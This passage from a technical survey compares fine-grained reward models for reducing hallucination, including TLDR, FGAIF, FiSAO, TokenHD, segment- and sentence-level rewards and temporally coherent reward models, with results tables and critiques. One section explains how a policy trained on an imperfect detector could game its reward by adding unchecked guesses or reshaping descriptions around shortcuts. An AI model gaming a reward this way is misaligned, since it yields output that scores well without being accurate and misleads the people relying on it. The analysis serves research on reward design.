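|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 25.5% | 24.0% |
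| Imitation, then human corrections | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| Imitation, then the model's own pairs | 11.3% | 8.6% |

Whole-response pairs did better than corrections, both with the imitation step and when Li and colleagues skipped it. Coverage on AMBER after both rounds was 51.1%, slightly above the original model's 50.1%, so the model did not reduce hallucination simply by mentioning fewer of the objects in the images.

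The comparison favours the model's own pairs partly because the second round used new pairs that reflected the updated model's mistakes, while the human pairs stayed the same. The selection score also adds information about the image that the corrections lack. Human corrections still contributed to the best result, because the imitation step used the RLHF-V data. But the human pairs were not the better training data for DPO, even though they showed precisely where the errors were.

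## TLDR and FGAIF: part-level reward models trained on machine-made labels

People marked the errors in M-HalDetect and corrected the errors in RLHF-V by hand, which limited each dataset to a few thousand images at most. Programs can label far more text. TLDR, a token-level reward model, learns from errors that a language model inserted into correct captions. FGAIF uses AI models to label a policy's own errors, trains reward models on those labels, and then uses the reward models to train the policy with PPO. This method reduced hallucination more than a holistic reward did. Nobody has reported reinforcement learning with TLDR, so the evidence about it is limited to detection and a few other uses.

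### Inserting errors into correct captions

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) started from two collections of human-written text about images. DOCCI has about 15,000 photographs with long captions. Visual Genome has 108,077 images with short questions and answers. Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only language model, merged the questions and answers for each image into one caption.

The same language model then made each caption false with as small an edit as possible. For example, it might change "A bag lies at his feet" to "A dog lies at his feet". A further prompt checked that the new caption was not just a paraphrase and contained the intended kind of error. A program then compared the two versions and labelled the changed tokens as bad and all others as good. This produced about 660,000 false captions from 109,000 correct ones, plus 1.2 million wrong answers to Visual Genome questions.

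TLDR reverses RLHF-V's procedure, but the errors in RLHF-V's data were ones a policy had made, while a language model generates TLDR's errors without seeing the image. Some of them may be recognisable from the text alone. If a caption mentions no writing, the prompt tells the model to invent some, such as words on a shirt. Another kind of edit produces sentences like "A man is not sitting on a bench", which few people would write about a photograph. A reward model could learn to penalise such phrases without using the image.

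### A score for every token

Fu and colleagues built reward models from two vision-language models, PaliGemma 3B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the internal representation $h_k$ at token $k$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{token } k \text{ is good}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_k + b)$$

TLDR applies the same $w$ and $b$ at every position and trains with a cross-entropy loss at every token of the response, so it needs no segment boundaries, unlike the segment model of Gunjal and colleagues.

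For comparison, the researchers trained a holistic model with the same network, captions and settings, but computed the loss only at the last token, using one label for the whole response.

They measured accuracy in three ways. Token accuracy is the share of tokens that the model classifies correctly. Sentence accuracy is the share of sentences for which the model's labels and the true labels give the same result, where a sentence counts as good only if all its tokens are labelled good. Response accuracy applies the same rule to the whole response, so a single token labelled bad makes the response count as bad. The table gives the results in per cent.

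| Model | Tokens | Sentences | Responses | Average precision on bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, TLDR | 98.6 | 86.5 | 83.1 | 41.3 |
| PaliGemma, holistic | – | – | 81.1 | – |
| Llama 3.2, TLDR | 98.9 | 90.8 | 88.2 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.2, holistic | – | – | 86.7 | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.5 | 66.9 | 52.9 | 19.7 |

Token-level training improved response accuracy by 2.0 points for PaliGemma and 1.5 for Llama. Switching from PaliGemma to Llama improved both kinds of reward model by more than five points. TLDR's labels also record where each error is, while the holistic model's labels record only whether a caption contains one, so this extra information helped little in judging whole responses.

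### Why 99% accuracy says little

GPT-4o classified 95.5% of tokens correctly but was barely better than chance at judging whole responses. More than 95% of the tokens in the data are good, so a program that calls every token good would also score above 95%.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 tokens are bad. A detector that flags nothing is 98% accurate. A detector that finds 12 of the bad tokens but wrongly flags 12 good ones also makes 20 mistakes, so it has the same accuracy even though it found most of the bad tokens.

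Average precision distinguishes these two detectors. It is computed by ranking tokens from most to least suspicious, finding the share of bad tokens among those ranked so far at each bad token, and averaging these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of bad tokens overall, which is below 5% here. TLDR's scores of 41.3% and 45.7% are therefore far above chance, but many good tokens still rank above bad ones. Average precision on good tokens is 99.8% for both models, which is as uninformative as token accuracy.

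### Spatial relations and divided suspicion

The small overall gain hides large differences between types of error. The table gives response accuracy for PaliGemma.

| Type of edit | Example | Holistic | TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | left of → right of | 74.1 | 60.2 |
| Visual attribute | yellow → blue | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Attribute binding | two objects swap colours | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| Object | dog → cat | 73.2 | 90.6 |
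| Counting | one duck → four ducks | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| Small object | a changed background detail | 79.0 | 75.0 |
| Text in the image | different words on a sign | 82.6 | 86.5 |
| Counterfactual | a soldier → a soldier with no sword | 87.3 | 90.0 |

TLDR is much better at recognising wrong objects than wrong spatial relations. Fu and colleagues suspect that the rule for whole responses is too harsh, because one token marked wrong is enough to reject a caption. But a harsh rule would mainly reject correct captions, which would lower accuracy for every type of error. If half the captions in each category are correct, and these are largely the same captions across categories, TLDR's 90.6% accuracy on objects means that it accepts at least 81% of the correct captions. Its 60.2% accuracy on spatial relations then means that it catches at most 39% of the false ones.

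A more likely cause is that no single token's probability of being wrong reaches the threshold. Suppose a caption makes three spatial statements, and a model assigns a 60% probability to exactly one of them being wrong, split evenly among the three. Each statement then has a 20% chance of being wrong, which is below the 50% threshold, so the caption passes. A holistic model with the same information would reject it. Combining the probabilities before applying a threshold could fix this, and Fu and colleagues suggest work in that direction.

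### Inserted errors are easier to find

TLDR's test captions contain the same kind of inserted errors as its training captions. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much easier such errors are to find than real ones. Annotators corrected long captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for 1,000 images, and the corrections showed where its real errors were. Another model then inserted new errors into the corrected captions. When asked to mark the false words, Gemini 3 Pro reached a token-level F1 score of 0.64 on the inserted errors and 0.10 on the real ones. GPT-5.4's score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.07, so the gap is not limited to Gemini, which may be especially bad at finding its own mistakes.

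Part of the difference comes from clues in the text. Wang and colleagues removed inserted errors that GPT-5.2 could identify without the image, and fed the results back to the model that wrote the errors. After two rounds, F1 scores with the image had dropped from 0.63 to 0.43 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.57 to 0.39 for Qwen3-VL-8B. TLDR did not filter its edits this way. Models ranked similarly on inserted and real errors, so synthetic tests may still show which detector is better, though not how well it will work.

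These were general-purpose models following a prompt, but a detector trained on inserted errors can sometimes find real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on false statements inserted into scientific peer reviews and tested them on 1,161 real reviews, 20 of which contained a hallucination. The best detector flagged all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the others. It therefore raised about 250 false alarms, more than twelve for every correct one.

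The number of false alarms depends partly on the mix of training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that trained detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate in their training data. A detector trained on summaries with few errors flagged too little, and one trained on a dataset in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations flagged too much. With synthetic data, developers choose this rate. TLDR's caption data has six false captions for every correct one, and each false caption usually has only one or two small changes. Real descriptions may have no errors or many, and *HAD* (2025), which trained a detector mostly on synthetic errors, acknowledges that such data cannot capture the full variety of natural ones.

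### What Fu and colleagues used TLDR for

The best evidence that locating errors helps comes from self-correction. Three vision-language models each captioned 800 images, and TLDR flagged 60 of the 2,400 captions. The models then tried to correct the flagged captions, either with the suspicious words pointed out or with only a general request to fix errors. Human judges found that 27 captions improved and 5 got worse with the words pointed out, while 8 improved and 5 got worse with the general request. Pointing out the words clearly helped, but only for the 2.5% of captions that TLDR had flagged.

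Fu and colleagues also used TLDR to measure how often models hallucinate. It flagged 1.6% of GPT-4o's captions and 17.5% of PaliGemma's, and models with fewer flagged tokens tended to do better on MMMU, a test of visual reasoning. The absolute rates look too low. Wang and colleagues' annotators found errors in 26% of the captions that Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, wrote for natural photographs, although those captions may have been longer. When people checked TLDR's results on captions by three other models, Fu and colleagues reported a false-negative rate of 9 to 11% for sentences, but they did not define the rate. If it means that TLDR missed errors in about 10% of all sentences, TLDR missed far more faulty sentences than it found, since it flagged under 3% of these models' sentences in the larger test.

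The third use was to improve the vision-language model inside TLDR. Fu and colleagues put the original word-predicting layer back and kept a quarter of the weight changes from reward training. Llama's accuracy on counting questions rose from 55.0% to 67.5%, and PaliGemma's from 69.2% to 71.7%. Keeping all the changes reduced PaliGemma's accuracy to 12.5%. The share of PaliGemma captions that TLDR flagged fell from 17.5% to 4.0%, but TLDR, which did the flagging, shares much of its training with the improved model.

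Fu and colleagues explain the improvement as a form of likelihood training, which makes good tokens more probable and bad ones less so. The loss does not do this directly, because it trains a classifier to label each token after it has appeared and does not include the probability of generating that token. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to use image features better, or benefited from over a million Visual Genome questions. Putting the word-predicting layer back on the holistic model would have helped test whether token labels mattered.

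Finally, three people correcting captions from an existing dataset took 33 seconds per caption with TLDR's highlights and 111 seconds without them. Other annotators checked the corrections, but the study did not compare the quality of those made with and without highlights. Someone who looks mainly at highlighted words will work faster but may overlook errors that TLDR missed.

### FGAIF: labelling the policy's own errors

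*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) avoided synthetic errors by sampling responses from the policy, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. A program split each response into sub-sentences, and ChatGPT broke these into atomic facts, statements too small to be partly true. For example, "A brown dog lies at the man's feet" contains an *existence* fact (there is a dog), an *attribute* fact (the dog is brown) and a *relation* fact (it lies at the man's feet). The newer LLaVA-1.5 then compared each fact with the image. If it judged any fact of a given type false, the sub-sentence received an error label for that type. A separate label marked sub-sentences with no facts of that type.

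LLaVA-1.5 also hallucinates, though Jing and Du argue that it is less likely to do so when checking a short statement than when writing a description. This is plausible, but if LLaVA-1.5 wrongly labels a dog as present in an image, the reward model is trained on that error.

Jing and Du trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model for each type of fact. They then ran PPO using Wu and colleagues' formula, with a penalty for each type of error. The table compares the full method with LLaVA-RLHF and with versions that lack some component. CHAIR is the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. POPE consists of yes/no questions about objects. The last column is the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination.

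| Training | CHAIR | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 81.0 | 67 |
| One holistic reward model, AI labels | 4.7 | 81.4 | 60 |
| FGAIF | 3.9 | 83.4 | 36 |
| FGAIF without existence | 4.7 | 81.5 | 56 |
| FGAIF without attributes | 4.1 | 82.4 | 45 |
| FGAIF without relations | 4.2 | 82.6 | 44 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 4.6 | 81.5 | 68 |

On MMHal-Bench's 96 questions, about 35 of FGAIF's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 58 with the holistic reward. That difference is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. Each type of reward contributes, and the existence reward contributes most.

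This comparison is stronger evidence for part-level rewards than Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, because both versions learned from AI labels. It still does not isolate the effect of granularity, since the holistic run also used one reward model instead of three and followed LLaVA-RLHF's training procedure. Jing and Du did not test the sum of FGAIF's scores as a single reward either.

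The gain in image descriptions is much smaller. The original LLaVA had a CHAIR score of 9.1%, and the version without reinforcement learning was already at 4.8%. Part-level rewards lowered this by less than a percentage point. The original's descriptions had an average length of 216, against 60 for FGAIF, so some of the total fall probably comes from the shorter descriptions. Length doesn't explain FGAIF's advantage over LLaVA-RLHF, whose descriptions are about as long as FGAIF's. On POPE's hardest questions, FGAIF is less accurate than LLaVA-RLHF 7B (79.6% against 80.7%), although Jing and Du state that it beats that model on every measure.

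### FiSAO: rewards from the image encoder

A policy's own image encoder can also supply token rewards, without any reward model to train. *Fine-Grained Verifiers* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a network that measures how well text matches an image. CLIP's scores for whole sentences had almost the same distribution whether the objects mentioned were correct or invented. Its scores for the object words themselves separated the two much better.

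Their method, FiSAO, uses a list of common objects. It first computes one average score for correct object words and another for invented ones. During PPO, an object word receives a reward if it scores more than a margin above the average for correct objects, and a penalty if it scores more than the same margin below the average for invented ones. All other words receive neither.

With a margin of 10, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.3% to 39.9%. It was 55.3% after PPO without the token rewards. But the share was 53.3% with a margin of 5 and 56.5% with a margin of 20, so nearly all the benefit depends on one setting, which Cui and colleagues also used for their main results. POVID, which uses GPT-assisted preference data and no reward model, reached 35.2%.

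### TokenHD: a token-level detector from 2026

Detectors for text have since improved, at least in mathematics. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called TokenHD on real solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Four AI critics marked the errors in each solution, and the researchers combined their labels, giving more weight to the more reliable critics.

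To deal with the scarcity of bad tokens, they weight the two parts of the loss. If a share $p$ of a solution's tokens is bad, and $a_k$ is the combined label (1 for bad, 0 for good) and $s_k$ the predicted probability that token $k$ is bad, the loss for that token is

$$\ell_k = -(1-p)\,a_k \log s_k \;-\; p\,(1-a_k)\log(1-s_k)$$

At $p = 0.05$, a bad token counts 19 times as much as a good one, so the two groups have equal total weight and a detector can no longer do well by labeling every token good.

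On incorrect solutions to Math-500, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of TokenHD had a token-level F1 score of 64.6%. The 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 63.6%, ahead of the 55.1% scored by one of the critics, QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. The strongest critic, o4-mini, scored 71.4%. In correct solutions, the larger version of TokenHD left 98.7% of tokens unflagged. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels, so these scores measure agreement with other AI models, although human raters judged the labels to be good.

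TokenHD's performance depends heavily on which model wrote the text it scores. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions instead of GPT-4o-mini, the F1 score on Math-500 fell to 41.4%. Adding Gemini's solutions and programming examples to the training data raised it only to 42.5%, though the programming examples helped a lot with code.

TokenHD's token scores can also guide best-of-n sampling. On problems that GPT-4o-mini had first got wrong, a majority vote among ten new solutions was right 25.8% of the time, while choosing the solution with the lowest average error probability was right 31.8% of the time. Judging each solution only by its least suspicious token worked best, at 35.2%. That token is not where the mistake is, so the scores evidently also carry information about the whole solution.

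Knowing where the errors were helped self-correction less with TokenHD than with TLDR. GPT-4o-mini fixed 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, 19.1% when TokenHD's scores were used to mark suspicious paragraphs, 19.9% when they were used to mark tokens, and still only 20.3% when given the exact test labels. A model that misread an image can look again at the right spot, but a model that cannot solve a problem may not be able to fix an error even when shown where it is.

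### A good detector can be a poor reward

Min and colleagues present TokenHD as a detector and suggest that it could also provide rewards, but they did not train a policy with it. A detector scores existing text, whereas a policy trained on those scores would change its text in response, which makes reward hacking possible. TokenHD performed worse on Gemini's solutions, which shows how much it can matter which model wrote the text, and reinforcement learning changes that model continually.

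If the reward model misses enough errors, the policy can raise its reward by guessing. Suppose a statement earns +1 if the reward model accepts it and −1 if not. If the model catches a share $q$ of false statements, a false statement earns $1 - 2q$ on average. TLDR catches at most 39% of false spatial relations by the estimate above, so a false one would earn at least +0.22 on average, while leaving it out earns nothing. The policy would therefore gain by adding spatial relations at random. Using only penalties, as FGAIF's formula does, removes this incentive but encourages the policy to say less.

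A detector can also score well by relying on a shortcut. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that an object's position in a description alone strongly predicts whether the model invented it. Position became a much less reliable predictor for many models when the prompt told them to mention small objects first. A reward based on such a shortcut would teach the policy to rearrange or shorten its descriptions, whether or not they became more accurate.

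Some weaknesses of detectors matter less in training. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tested signals based on a model's own token probabilities. These signals distinguish the first token of a false span from true text fairly well, but are barely better than chance on later tokens in the span. If the policy writes "a dog with a red collar" when there is no dog, penalising "dog" may be enough, because the collar depends on the dog.

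*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses detectors in reinforcement learning. The detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One probe finds doubtful claims, the policy retracts or corrects them, and scores from other probes reward it for doing this well. On held-out data, the first probe ranked a false claim above a true one 94% of the time. In use, at a fixed threshold, it caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false.

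The whole system reduced hallucination by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from fewer false claims in the policy's first drafts. The rest came from the corrections and their influence on the text that followed. The reward applied to corrections and not to first drafts, so a reward aimed at the drafts might have improved them more. The trained policy made about as many checkable claims per response as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so saying less does not explain the improvement in its first drafts.

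## Learning part-level scores from whole-response preferences

Most of the reward models described so far learned from labels that mark where the errors are. Ordinary preference data records only which of two responses an annotator preferred, but researchers have used it to train models that score segments, sentences or tokens. The network scores each part, a formula combines these scores into a total, and training adjusts the network until the totals predict the annotators' choices. Policies trained on the part scores have often done somewhat better than policies trained on a single score for the whole response. The part scores may still misidentify the faulty part, because many ways of dividing a total fit the same preferences.

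### Cutting text where the next word is uncertain

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score segments of a few words because they consider single tokens too small. A fragment such as "Brit" gets its meaning from the tokens after it, but a network that processes text from left to right scores the fragment before it processes those tokens.

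They find the segment boundaries with the model that PPO will later start from. Before each token $i$, this model assigns a probability $p_i(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities is

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v) \log p_i(v)$$

The entropy $H_i$ is low when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are plausible. A new segment starts at token $i$ if $H_i$ exceeds a cutoff, which was 1.75 in most of the experiments. With natural logarithms, a choice among six equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1.79, just above the cutoff. After "A man sits on a park", the model is probably almost sure of "bench", so that word stays in the same segment. After the full stop, the text could continue in many ways, so a new segment starts.

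This requires no labels, and it adds little computation because PPO already runs the starting model to calculate the drift penalty. But uncertainty is only a rough guide to meaning. If men in parks often have dogs with them, a model may write "with his dog" so confidently that the invented dog ends up in the same segment as the real man.

A higher cutoff produces longer segments. Yin and colleagues got weaker policies with a cutoff of 1.5 than with cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25. They say segments in this better range average 10 to 22 tokens, but they also give the average as 3 to 7 words. These figures don't match, because most English words are one or two tokens long.

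### Training on averages, then maximising a sum

To compare two responses, the reward model averages the segment scores of each one:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is a segment, $s_t$ is all the text before it, including the prompt, and $T$ is the number of segments. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with $e$ in place of the holistic score. Yin and colleagues chose the average after reading examples from their training data, in which the preferred responses contained more of the key phrases that answered the question. They note that other datasets may need a different formula.

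However, PPO maximises the sum of the rewards, so the two stages can rank responses differently. Suppose one response has two segments that score 1.0 each, and another has four that score 0.8 each. The reward model ranks the shorter response higher because its average is higher (1.0 against 0.8), but PPO favours the longer one because its sum is higher (3.2 against 2.0).

When the reward model predicts preferences from average segment scores but PPO uses their sum, the preference data can't determine how much PPO should reward length. Adding 1 to every segment score raises every response's average by 1, so the predicted preferences don't change. But it raises the sum by 1 for each segment, which favors long responses, while subtracting 1 from every score favors short ones.

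The raw scores therefore need adjusting before PPO can use them. Yin and colleagues found that typical segment scores vary with the position in the response, so they fit a mean and a standard deviation that depend on position. If $p = t/T$ is the relative position of segment $t$, then

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

They estimate the four constants by linear regression on a calibration dataset. They then subtract the mean from each segment's score, divide by the standard deviation, and split the result evenly among the segment's tokens.

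For example, let $w_\mu = 0.5$ and $b_\mu = 1$. The second of eight segments has $p = 0.25$, so its expected score is 0.31. If the standard deviation at that position is 0.8, a raw score of 0.71 becomes 0.5. If the segment has five tokens, each token gets a reward of 0.1.

The next table shows how much these steps matter for Phi-3 mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500. In both, another language model acts as the judge and compares the policy's answers with a reference model's. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

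| Version of the method | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| No normalisation | 19.64% | 29.9% | 2,446 |
| One mean and deviation for all segments | 17.34% | 31.3% | 2,420 |
| Mean and deviation of final segments only | 20.30% | 29.2% | 2,551 |
| Segment's reward on one token, zero on the rest | 25.98% | 39.1% | 2,666 |
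| Segment's full reward on every token | 26.34% | 23.0% | 1,795 |

Subtracting a single mean also removes the arbitrary constant, but it worked no better than leaving the scores unchanged. Adjusting for position evidently matters more than removing the constant, at least in these runs.

The "one token" version gives every segment the same total reward as the full method, so the best policy is the same, and it shifts the reward's position by only a few words. Even so, its AlpacaEval rate is five points lower and its Arena-Hard rate is five points higher. Some of this could be noise, since the tables don't show how much results vary between repeated training runs. Either way, small choices in implementation can change the results by as much as the choice between segments and whole responses.

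### Segments against whole responses and tokens

Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each granularity and ran PPO with each. Each pair of columns below lists AlpacaEval first and Arena-Hard second.

| Reward used in PPO | Phi-3 mini | | Phi-3.1 mini | | Llama 3 8B | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 18.9 | 25.1 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
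| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 22.5 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 30.4 |

Segment rewards have the highest win rate in all six columns. The gains over a holistic reward range from 3 to 12 percentage points, and a win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The smaller gains would be weak evidence on their own, but consistent gains across three starting models make chance a less likely explanation. The "Sentence" row is an imperfect test of sentence-level rewards because the program also split the text at commas and colons.

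Two further runs on Phi-3 mini separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of how PPO uses it. With the segment model's average as a single reward for the whole response, the win rates were 27.2% and 30.9%, about the same as with the ordinary holistic model. So learning segment scores did not make the model better at scoring complete responses. The gain appeared only when PPO received the scores separately. This comparison comes close to the control missing from the experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Jing and Du, but the two versions also differ in their totals, since one uses an average and the other a normalised sum.

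Using the holistic model to score segments instead made the policy worse than before training, at 14.4% and 11.1%, and shortened its AlpacaEval answers from 1,473 characters to 691. A holistic model learns to score only finished responses, and its training does not make its scores for unfinished ones meaningful.

These win rates don't measure hallucination. The closest test in the paper is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Phi-3 mini scored 54.4 before PPO, 55.1 after holistic training and 54.7 after segment-level training. On this evidence, scoring segments helped the policy write answers that a judge prefers but did not make it more truthful.

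### Weighting the change that each sentence makes

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use larger parts and a different way of combining them. A trained segmenter finds the sentence boundaries, because punctuation alone is unreliable in code and mathematics. If $R_i$ is the network's score for the text up to the end of sentence $i$, the response scores

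$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(R_i - R_{i-1})$$

Each sentence thus receives the change in score it causes, multiplied by a weight. If the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel, as in the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, and the model would be holistic again, apart from a possible factor for the number of sentences. The difference from a holistic model therefore comes entirely from the weights. The network learns them through an attention mechanism, which compares its representation of the finished response with its representation after each sentence.

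The three sentences about the man, the invented dog and the tree have changes of +1, −1 and +1. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give the description a total of 0, while equal weights give it 0.33. If the preference data supports it, the model can learn to give a false sentence more weight than the true ones around it.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known preferences, the sentence model was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average than a holistic model trained on the same data. Qiu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the policy trained on sentence rewards to each alternative.

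| Alternative | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Holistic model, one reward | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token-level model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence model, scores added into one reward | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Holistic model, score changes as sentence rewards | 76.5% | 59.5% |

Correcting for length nearly eliminates the advantage over the holistic model. The corrected win rate of 51.4% on 805 prompts is within one standard error of an even split.

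The fourth row is the cleanest comparison of credit granularity with learned rewards so far. Both policies used the same reward model and the same total reward for each response, and differed only in where the reward was placed. Separate rewards did better, by a clear margin in the raw win rate and a borderline one after the correction. Qiu and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences between training runs could also have contributed.

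In the last row, a holistic model scored each partial response, and the reward for each sentence was the change in score after adding it. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged. Yet the sentence-trained policy beat the policy trained this way almost as often as it beat the untrained starting policy. Training may never get near the best policy if the intermediate scores are mostly noise. The same method worked for toxicity because Perspective could already score short pieces of text sensibly.

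An example in the paper shows that these comparisons measure factual accuracy poorly. When asked about strange Christmas traditions, the token-trained and sentence-trained policies both wrote that adults in England fill their own stockings. Qiu and colleagues mark this as an error in the token-trained policy's answer but not in the sentence-trained policy's answer, which they call accurate and comprehensive.

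### Partial scores as predictions of the final score

The failure of holistic models on unfinished text has a direct remedy, which is to train them on unfinished text. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, does this with temporally coherent reward modelling. The score after $k$ tokens should equal the average final score of responses that begin this way:

$$r(x, y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le k}\big]$$

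The method adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, each applied to both responses in a pair. If a response ends at token $K$ and $r_k$ is the score after token $k$, the added terms for that response are

$$0.01 \sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2 \;+\; 0.1 \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2$$

The $r_K$ term pulls every partial score towards the final one, and the other term pulls each score towards the next. In both terms, training treats the later score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. The expected squared error is smallest when the earlier score equals the average of the later scores. For example, if half of the responses with a certain beginning end at 2 and half at 0, the best score for that beginning is 1.

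This is what a value model in PPO learns. In the bench example, a temporally coherent model that accurately predicted the expected totals would assign the dog sentence a change of −1.6 without having seen a label for that sentence.

To test the partial scores, Nikulkov cut the responses in each pair to half their length and checked whether each model still ranked the preferred one higher. With Qwen3 32B, accuracy was 60.1% for an ordinary holistic model and 88.9% for the coherent one. On complete responses, the two were nearly equal (93.5% and 93.6%). With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the half-length responses was 51.1% for the holistic model and 84.7% for the coherent one.

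The partial scores still only approximate the expected final score. When a partial score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the predictions were too cautious. The scores also depend on the continuations in the training data, and a policy that has changed during reinforcement learning may continue the text differently.

Nikulkov then used the model in PPO as both the reward model and the value model. Keeping it frozen in both roles cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A version with a small trainable addition for the value model produced a policy about as good as ordinary PPO's. A judge preferred its answers in 33.7% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 34.3%. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the partial scores served only as a baseline for the expected reward, not as rewards for particular tokens. The experiment supports using the method to save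 computation, but does not test whether its token scores would improve a policy.

### Many divisions fit the same preferences

Preferences between whole responses constrain the total score of a response. They constrain the scores of its parts only indirectly, because one scoring rule must fit many responses. If annotators reject many otherwise similar descriptions that contain a sentence about a dog, a rule that gives that sentence a low score will fit the data well. But other rules can fit exactly as well, even with unlimited data.

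Suppose a model scores true sentences +1 and false ones −1. Now change the rule so that a false sentence earns 2 more and whatever comes directly after it earns 2 less. The description of the bench changes as follows:

| Rule | Man (true) | Dog (false) | Tree (true) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Altered | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

If the false sentence is the last one, the end-of-text token takes the deduction. Every possible response keeps its total, so both rules predict every preference equally well, but the altered rule praises the invented dog and blames the real tree. In general, let $g$ be any function of the text so far that is zero for an empty response and for a finished one. Then the scores

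$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_t)$$

have the same total as $r$ for every response, because the $g$ terms cancel. Averages over segments stay the same too, so the problem also affects the model by Yin and colleagues.

In practice, the network and its training favour some rules over others. A rule that penalises the dog directly is simpler than one that delays the penalty, and a network may learn it more easily. Temporally coherent training explicitly sets each token's score to the change in the expected final score. That change reflects what the token implies about the rest of the response, which is not always an error in the token itself. A clumsy opening may lower the score because clumsy writers make more mistakes later. Nikulkov's model also lowered its score when a correct answer, "Rome", continued with the harmless words "also known as", because an error might follow,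 and raised it again once the true nickname "The Eternal City" appeared.

A plausible heat map is therefore weak evidence. Yin and colleagues show one in which their model gives repeated sentences low rewards while a token-level model rewards parts of them. Qiu and colleagues show one in which useful advice scores higher than a complaint. Both are reasonable illustrations, but a reader can't tell from single examples how often the scores would be wrong.

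The same applies to methods that leave the holistic model unchanged and divide its score afterwards. Chan and colleagues use attention to divide the score. A developer could also use gradients, which measure how much the score changes when a token's representation changes slightly. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replace one sentence at a time, divide the score among sentences based on how much each replacement changes it, and then divide each sentence's share among its tokens. In their experiments, dividing the score directly among tokens made training less stable at aggressive settings. At best, all these methods show what influenced the holistic model's score, even when that score is wrong.

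Checking whether part-level scores locate errors correctly requires labels for the parts, at least in the test data. ProcessBench provides these labels for mathematics, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter coherent model on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. Its F1 score was 44.9, compared with 24.7 for dividing the score according to attention and 43.2 for token scores derived from a DPO-trained model. Outcome labels can thus teach a model a good deal about where errors are. The same method reached only 23.7 when trained on general preferences, so this ability depends heavily on the training data.

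Models trained on step labels scored from 26.6, for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B (the same network as Nikulkov's), to 78.3, for a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. This range overlaps with the scores of models trained on outcome labels, but the models differ too much in size and training to isolate the effect of the labels.

### Step labels in mathematics

The earlier *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of labels more directly. People labeled the steps of solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so the step labels contain no more information than an outcome label for a correct solution, but add the position of the first mistake for a wrong one.

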